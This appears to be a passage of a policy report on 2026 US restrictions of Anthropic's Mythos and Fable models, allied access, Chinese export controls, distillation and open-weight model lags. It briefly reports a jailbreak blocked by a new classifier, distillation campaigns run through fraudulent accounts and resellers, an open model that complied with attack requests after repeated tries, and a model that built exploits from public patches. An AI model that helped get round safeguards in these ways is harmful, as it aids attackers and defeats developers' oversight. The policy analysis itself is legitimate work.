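On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both versions, and the next day Fable 5 returned to users around the world after 19 days without public access.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

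Under the sharing rule, a filter can make a large difference. In the earlier example, a holder that couldn't tell crop questions from questions about software flaws did better to refuse them all once more than about one in twelve concerned a flaw. If a filter stops 99% of the questions about flaws, the average loss from each one falls from 45 to 0.45, while each crop question still brings a gain of 4. Answering is then worthwhile until about nine in ten questions concern flaws. But Anthropic's 99% refers to a single technique, and a new jailbreak could get past the filter.

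The government also gained from the settlement. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, provide staff to work with its testers, and give it "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the order. But the order, like the pause in intelligence for Ukraine, ended with a concession from the party that had lost access.

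On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI objected to making this process the norm, arguing that it keeps the best tools from those who need them, including "cyber defenders, and global partners". Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, after the government approved a broad release. Until then, most American companies had no access, and neither did anyone abroad.

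### What allied governments asked for

Britain asked for an exemption from the June order. White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of one, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026).

Other allies wanted a general arrangement. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in mid-June, leaders discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), citing diplomats, says this would have helped G7 countries build defences against rivals such as China. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appeared to support fair access to AI products, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). But RUSI found that the leaders' meeting with the companies produced nothing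 conclusive.

On 1 July the European Commission said it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos. It was arranging a regular dialogue on technology with Washington, but would not negotiate over EU laws. The United Arab Emirates wanted a say in the rules. Its assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should help set common standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

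In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. They could offer this cooperation in return for access to the best models, but Washington was still restricting their access when they joined.

Some allies also started planning to do without American AI. RUSI describes a group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, that announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. The Commission had proposed measures to build up European AI and computing. Neither plan can replace Mythos soon, but if allies do build alternatives, the United States will lose customers and some of the influence that comes from supplying them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*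 (2026) that the sudden ban showed American officials no longer cared about their own programme to export AI.

### When Britain's testers had to wait

In September Britain lost its early access too, when Anthropic released an updated model, Mythos 5.1, only to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

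Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. An official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also quotes a blunter reason from the official: "Because they're American companies".

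The White House dropped the request within weeks, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration. AISI then got the next model, Mythos 5.2, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes results from a pre-release version.

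Britain still can't be sure of getting the next model, because the American rules are secret and it can't easily meet conditions it hasn't seen. In August the White House decided to show its testing framework only to the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

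### What stayed open

The restrictions covered only a few models. The June order left all of Anthropic's other models available, including Claude Opus 4.8, its strongest general model before Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also remained on sale. A health ministry that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have asked Opus 4.8 that evening how to store vaccines, and would probably have got a good answer.

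Access to the less restricted models widened later in the year. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its invitation-only arrangement with three levels of access that security teams can apply for, all including Mythos 5.1 and later models. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for it, while Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards, is open to the public. An applicant in Brazil can therefore request access that only chosen partners had in April, though this doesn't show how many foreign applicants succeed.

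The US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again after the June controls ended, Axios noted. A foreign bank that builds its defences around one of these models has to plan for losing it overnight.

### China's draft would restrict the model but not its answers

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company might need a licence to install a restricted model on servers in Jakarta, but people in Jakarta could still send questions to the same model running in China.

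The American order of 12 June did the reverse by cutting off foreigners' access to answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models were already on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, and foreigners had received only the answers.

Like the "black box" rule for enrichment plants, the Chinese draft lets the customer have the product while the supplier keeps the technology. This suits a government that wants foreign customers but doesn't want to help competitors do without China. China's commerce ministry also said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports.

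The Chinese and American measures are only partly comparable, because China has published a draft of a general rule, while the United States issued an emergency order about one company's product. If the Chinese government learned of a dangerous jailbreak, it might also cut off foreign users, regardless of what its export list allowed. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

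### Misuse, advantage or compute?

The American restrictions have three possible explanations: fear of misuse, a wish to stay ahead of other states, and a shortage of compute. The table compares each explanation with the main decisions.

| Decision | Fear of misuse | Advantage over other states | Shortage of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives Mythos Preview first to those who maintain critical software | Fits well | Fits in part, since most were American | Possible |
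| The June order bars foreigners, including allies | Fits in part | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| The government lifts the order after Anthropic adds a filter | Fits well | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| OpenAI holds GPT-5.6 back from most Americans too | Fits well | Doesn't fit | Possible |
| Britain's testers have to wait for American tests | Fits poorly | Fits well | Doesn't fit |

Fear of misuse explains the timing best. The restrictions began with models that were unusually good at finding software flaws, tightened when someone found a jailbreak and eased once Anthropic had dealt with it. The reason the June order restricted access by nationality is less clear, since an American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one and a British hospital's security team is not a threat. The government may have used export controls, which limit what foreigners may receive, because it had no other tool that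 worked as fast. If so, the order's wording is weaker evidence of the government's motives than it seems.

The treatment of AISI is the best evidence for the advantage view. Its testers had examined earlier models and were more likely to find a jailbreak than to exploit one. American officials wanted their own systems repaired before even a close ally had the model, much as rich governments vaccinated their own healthy adults before sending doses abroad. They wanted to go first, which is a milder aim than keeping Britain behind permanently.

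The US government let Fable 5 return worldwide within three weeks, and the administration's AI Action Plan, quoted by Brookings, makes it official policy to "drive adoption of American AI systems" throughout the world. A government that mainly wanted to keep other countries behind would not have done either. The United States can gain influence by supplying AI as well as by withholding it, because countries that rely on its models have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

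Fear of misuse is also hard to separate from desire for an advantage when a model is especially good at breaking into computers. American officials may fear that a rival will use Mythos against the United States. They may equally want to keep that ability for themselves, and the NSA was already using the model. Both motives would lead the government to keep Mythos from China, and both give it some reason to worry about leaks from friendly countries.

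Limited compute is the weakest explanation for the government's decisions. Foreigners could still use Anthropic's other models, which run on the same kinds of chips. Anthropic could also have afforded to serve the new Glasswing partners. The $100 million of free use came to about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations. At that rate, 150 more would use $300 million at list prices. If supplying this cost Anthropic a fifth of the list price, it would spend $60 million, less than 1% of what it spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

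The companies rationed some access because they lacked capacity, but not by country. For the first week after Fable 5 returned, subscribers on most plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on it. After that, they needed credits. OpenAI planned to offer an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, running on Cerebras chips, to selected customers first while it expanded capacity.

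## Can the holder of a strong AI keep its answers to itself?

The American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, but most foreigners could still use the company's older models or a competitor's. An optimist could conclude that broken promises matter less for AI than they did for vaccines, because countries will get the answers anyway.

### Access without a promise

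Optimists argue that nobody can withhold something easy to copy for long, because they would have to block every route to it. A company that has spent billions on a model wants customers, so it will sell answers to most countries. If it refuses one, a competitor may sell there instead or release the weights of a model that is nearly as good. If every provider refuses, people with access can still pass answers on or use them to train another model.

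Suppose five companies have good enough models and each has a 70% chance of refusing to serve a country. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. But companies under the same government don't decide independently. If all five are American, one order from Washington could make them all refuse, so having several suppliers helps the country most when they are in different countries.

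In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, since more people can use what already exists. He worried that in the long term, if developers can all see each other's methods and code, the race between them gets tighter, and the leader may no longer be able to delay to make its system safer without losing its lead. A developer may therefore have a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one.

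### How one model learns from another's answers

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a strong model's abilities using only its answers, without access to its weights. The developer puts many questions to the strong model, called the teacher, keeps the best answers, and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar ones. Vaccines don't leak in this way, since nobody can learn to make a vaccine just by receiving doses.

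In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and put together 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use one expensive question repeatedly. A model trained on another's answers, a method called distillation, doesn't acquire everything the original can do, and training it still takes compute. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

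Distillation is legal and common. AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They object when competitors distill those models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from training competing models on the answers they receive.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax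 switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, involving 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Uren 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have, which helps to explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. They can also be cheap. If each exchange were as short as the 10-cent questions in the earlier example, all 28.8 million would cost about $3 million at Fable 5.2's list price. Coding tasks would cost more, but Google's computing bill for training Gemini Ultra was $191 million.

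People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and data. China's commerce ministry calls distillation a common and neutral technique, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own systems, but it can't see how much they improved someone else's model. It also has an interest in the answer, since it used distillation to argue for tighter export controls, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

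### Leakage gives providers a reason to sell less

A provider loses more by selling answers if they can train a competitor. Suppose each month of lead over its competitors earns a company $50 million, and $3 million worth of answers lets one of them catch up a month sooner. The company would lose about $47 million by selling those answers, even if they cost almost nothing to produce. Leicht thinks developers can't tolerate this for long, because they would have only about six months to earn back their research costs before someone distilled the resulting model. He expects them to check identities more strictly and put more limits on who gets access.

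Anthropic has already tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It also said it was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a method of extracting the model's reasoning. These measures also affect honest users. A small university in a poor country may find it harder to prove its identity than a large American bank does.

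Uren doubts that anything short of a ban will stop the leaks. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a grey market supplies it. Resellers provide foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and some travel to low-income countries to recruit people who will pass an identity check in person. Chinese users may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because some resellers also sell conversation records to companies that train models. Uren thinks the June export controls probably would have stopped distillation, but only because they stopped everyone from using the models.

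There is some evidence that milder measures slow distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that the Chinese company Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One unnamed source partly attributed the delay to better safeguards against distillation. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, and the report describes a delay of a few months rather than a halt.

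A company can prevent distillation by using a model only in-house, since outsiders then have no answers to learn from. It would give up the revenue from selling access, but it may accept that if the model is valuable enough for its own research or for its government. The optimist's argument is weakest in this case, because sales and distillation both require outsiders to have access. A competitor could still build an equally good model on its own, or a spy could steal the weights.

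### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Open-weight models are the best evidence for the optimist. Several groups have measured how far they trail the best closed models, whose weights the owners keep private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a set of tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, made a similar comparison. Two other studies tested only the skills needed to attack computers: AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

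| Source and date | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacking computers | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Attacking computers | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | About 3 months |
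| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | About 6 months |

The results depend on which tests are used and when the comparison is made. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December no open model had beaten it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. These figures also cover only models that the public can use. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so they may be further ahead than the table shows.

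Companies have several reasons to give away their models' weights. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because it didn't have enough compute to serve them. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights could spread the model much further, because other companies could run it on their own computers. A company that is behind its competitors also loses less by giving its model away, since customers who want the best model would have gone elsewhere anyway.

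China may gain influence too. ORF Middle East, a research institute, reports that Chinese models handled over 45% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in April 2026, up from under 2% in October 2024. The institute sees cheap open-weight models as part of a strategy to spread Chinese AI worldwide.

These reasons can change. Meta let anyone download its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, but according to Epoch AI's data, Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, is available only through the company's own interface. If Moonshot or Z.AI took the lead, they would have more to lose by releasing their best models. Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December makes the supply of good open models a little safer, because they no longer all come from China.

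Even a holder that wants an advantage over a rival has less reason to refuse to share an answer if the rival can soon get it elsewhere. Suppose an answer benefits the rival by 10 a month, the holder loses 0.3 for each unit of that benefit, and the holder would get 15 in return for sharing. If refusing keeps the answer from the rival for a year, the holder would lose 0.3 × 120 = 36 by sharing, so it refuses. If an open model will give the same answer in four months, the holder would lose only 0.3 × 40 = 12, so it shares. This assumes the benefit is the same every month. If the rival could do most of the damage in the first few weeks, the holder would still gain a lot from a four-month delay.

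### When an older model is enough

A nurse who asks an AI how much of a malaria drug to give a child needs the right dose, which doesn't depend on the model used by the hospital across the border. A teacher who wants ten exercises on fractions is in the same position. A newer model might recognise a rare disease that an older one misses. Patients can therefore die because their doctors use an old model, but they don't become sicker because doctors in another country have a better one.

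Most office work seems to be like this. ORF Middle East argues that open-weight models only have to be good enough for most business tasks, and that the Chinese ones already are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that companies had been paying Anthropic to do. Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's older Opus 4.5.

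Trading is different because traders compete for the same profit. If a share trades at $100 and the company's new accounts show that it is worth $110, the first fund to work this out with its AI can buy until the price reaches $110. A fund that reaches the same conclusion an hour later gets nothing. Like the farmer with the weather forecast, the first fund profits because the others don't know yet.

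War is similar. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI models to generations of fighter aircraft. A small fleet of the newest planes can do well against a larger fleet several generations older, even if the older planes were very good in their day.

Defending computers falls in between. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, because defenders who can use the best closed models can repair their software before attackers get the same abilities from an open one. A country without access to the closed models doesn't get that head start. It also has to worry about attackers who have access, such as a hostile government with a strong model of its own.

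Attackers don't always need the newest model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Users needed the update sooner, and a better AI might not have helped them much, because the developers had already found and repaired the flaws.

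### What the provider can take back

A government can't recall a vaccine dose once a nurse has injected it. Downloaded model weights are nearly as hard to recall, because someone may have copied them. But a provider can end hosted access within an hour, leaving the user with only the answers it has already received.

AISI counts this permanence among the benefits of open weights, since a hospital or ministry can build on a model that no provider can change or withdraw. It is also the main danger, because if a model turns out to help attackers, its developer can't monitor them, block them or take the model back. People who have the weights can also often remove the model's safeguards. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused to help with an attack, but usually complied after a few more attempts.

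A provider may be more willing to offer access if it can later withdraw it. Anthropic would probably not have let 150 more organisations use Mythos if each had received a permanent copy. A country that accepts hosted access may get a better model than it could download, but it risks losing that model overnight. A country with its own copy of an older model would keep it after a cut-off and only gradually fall behind the newest models.

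Countries can combine hosted and open-weight models. A hospital could use a hosted model every day and keep an open-weight one ready on its own computers, much as it keeps a generator for power cuts. It would need to buy the hardware and test the substitute in advance, and it would still have to trust the developer. ORF Middle East points out that the makers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and methods secret, so users can't rule out hidden flaws.

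### Three ways to make access more secure

Under Leicht's proposal to trade cheap energy for guaranteed access, the country could respond to a broken promise by cutting off power to the company's data centre. The company does better to keep its promise if an idle data centre would cost it more than it would gain by withdrawing access, for example if the loss would be $3 billion and the gain $1 billion.

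The American government would lose less from an idle data centre than the company would, so it may order a cut-off anyway. Leicht expects companies with money at stake abroad to lobby against such an order. Their lobbying might help, but American rules already apply to overseas data centres. The Business Times reported that since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has used licences to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in other countries. The proposal also does little for countries with no cheap power to offer. If they sign a contract that guarantees access without a penalty like the idle data centre, it gives them no more protection than a promise.

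In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies form a partnership to build their own frontier models. Each member would contribute what it has, such as Sweden's low-carbon electricity, and would be guaranteed access to the results. The members would hold the AI themselves, so Washington could no longer switch it off with an order to an American company. But they would still have to keep their promises to one another. India was able to stop vaccine exports because the factory was in India, and the country that hosted the partnership's computers would have similar power unless the other members had copies of the models' weights.

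The partnership would also struggle to keep up. Europe has about a tenth as much AI compute in operation as the United States. New methods let data centres in different countries train one model together, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the newest of these work for the largest models. The members would also have to buy chips from abroad. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead suggests a partnership led by the United States, with access to advanced chips as a main reason to join. That partnership would have more compute, but would leave its members exposed to the government that cut them off in June.

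A developer could also share control of the weights with several parties. For example, it could encrypt them and split the key among five countries so that any three could unlock the model together. If each country has a 10% chance of refusing and they decide independently, the chance that too many refuse is below 1%. If unlocking the model required all five countries, there would be a 41% chance that at least one refused.

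This arrangement would take away the developer's power to withdraw that model, which is a bigger change than giving it a new incentive to behave well. Any three of the countries could also run the model without the developer's safeguards, and each place that stored the weights would be another target for thieves, so the developer might never agree. Even if it did, the five countries would need the next model within a year or so, with only the developer's promise to hand it over too.
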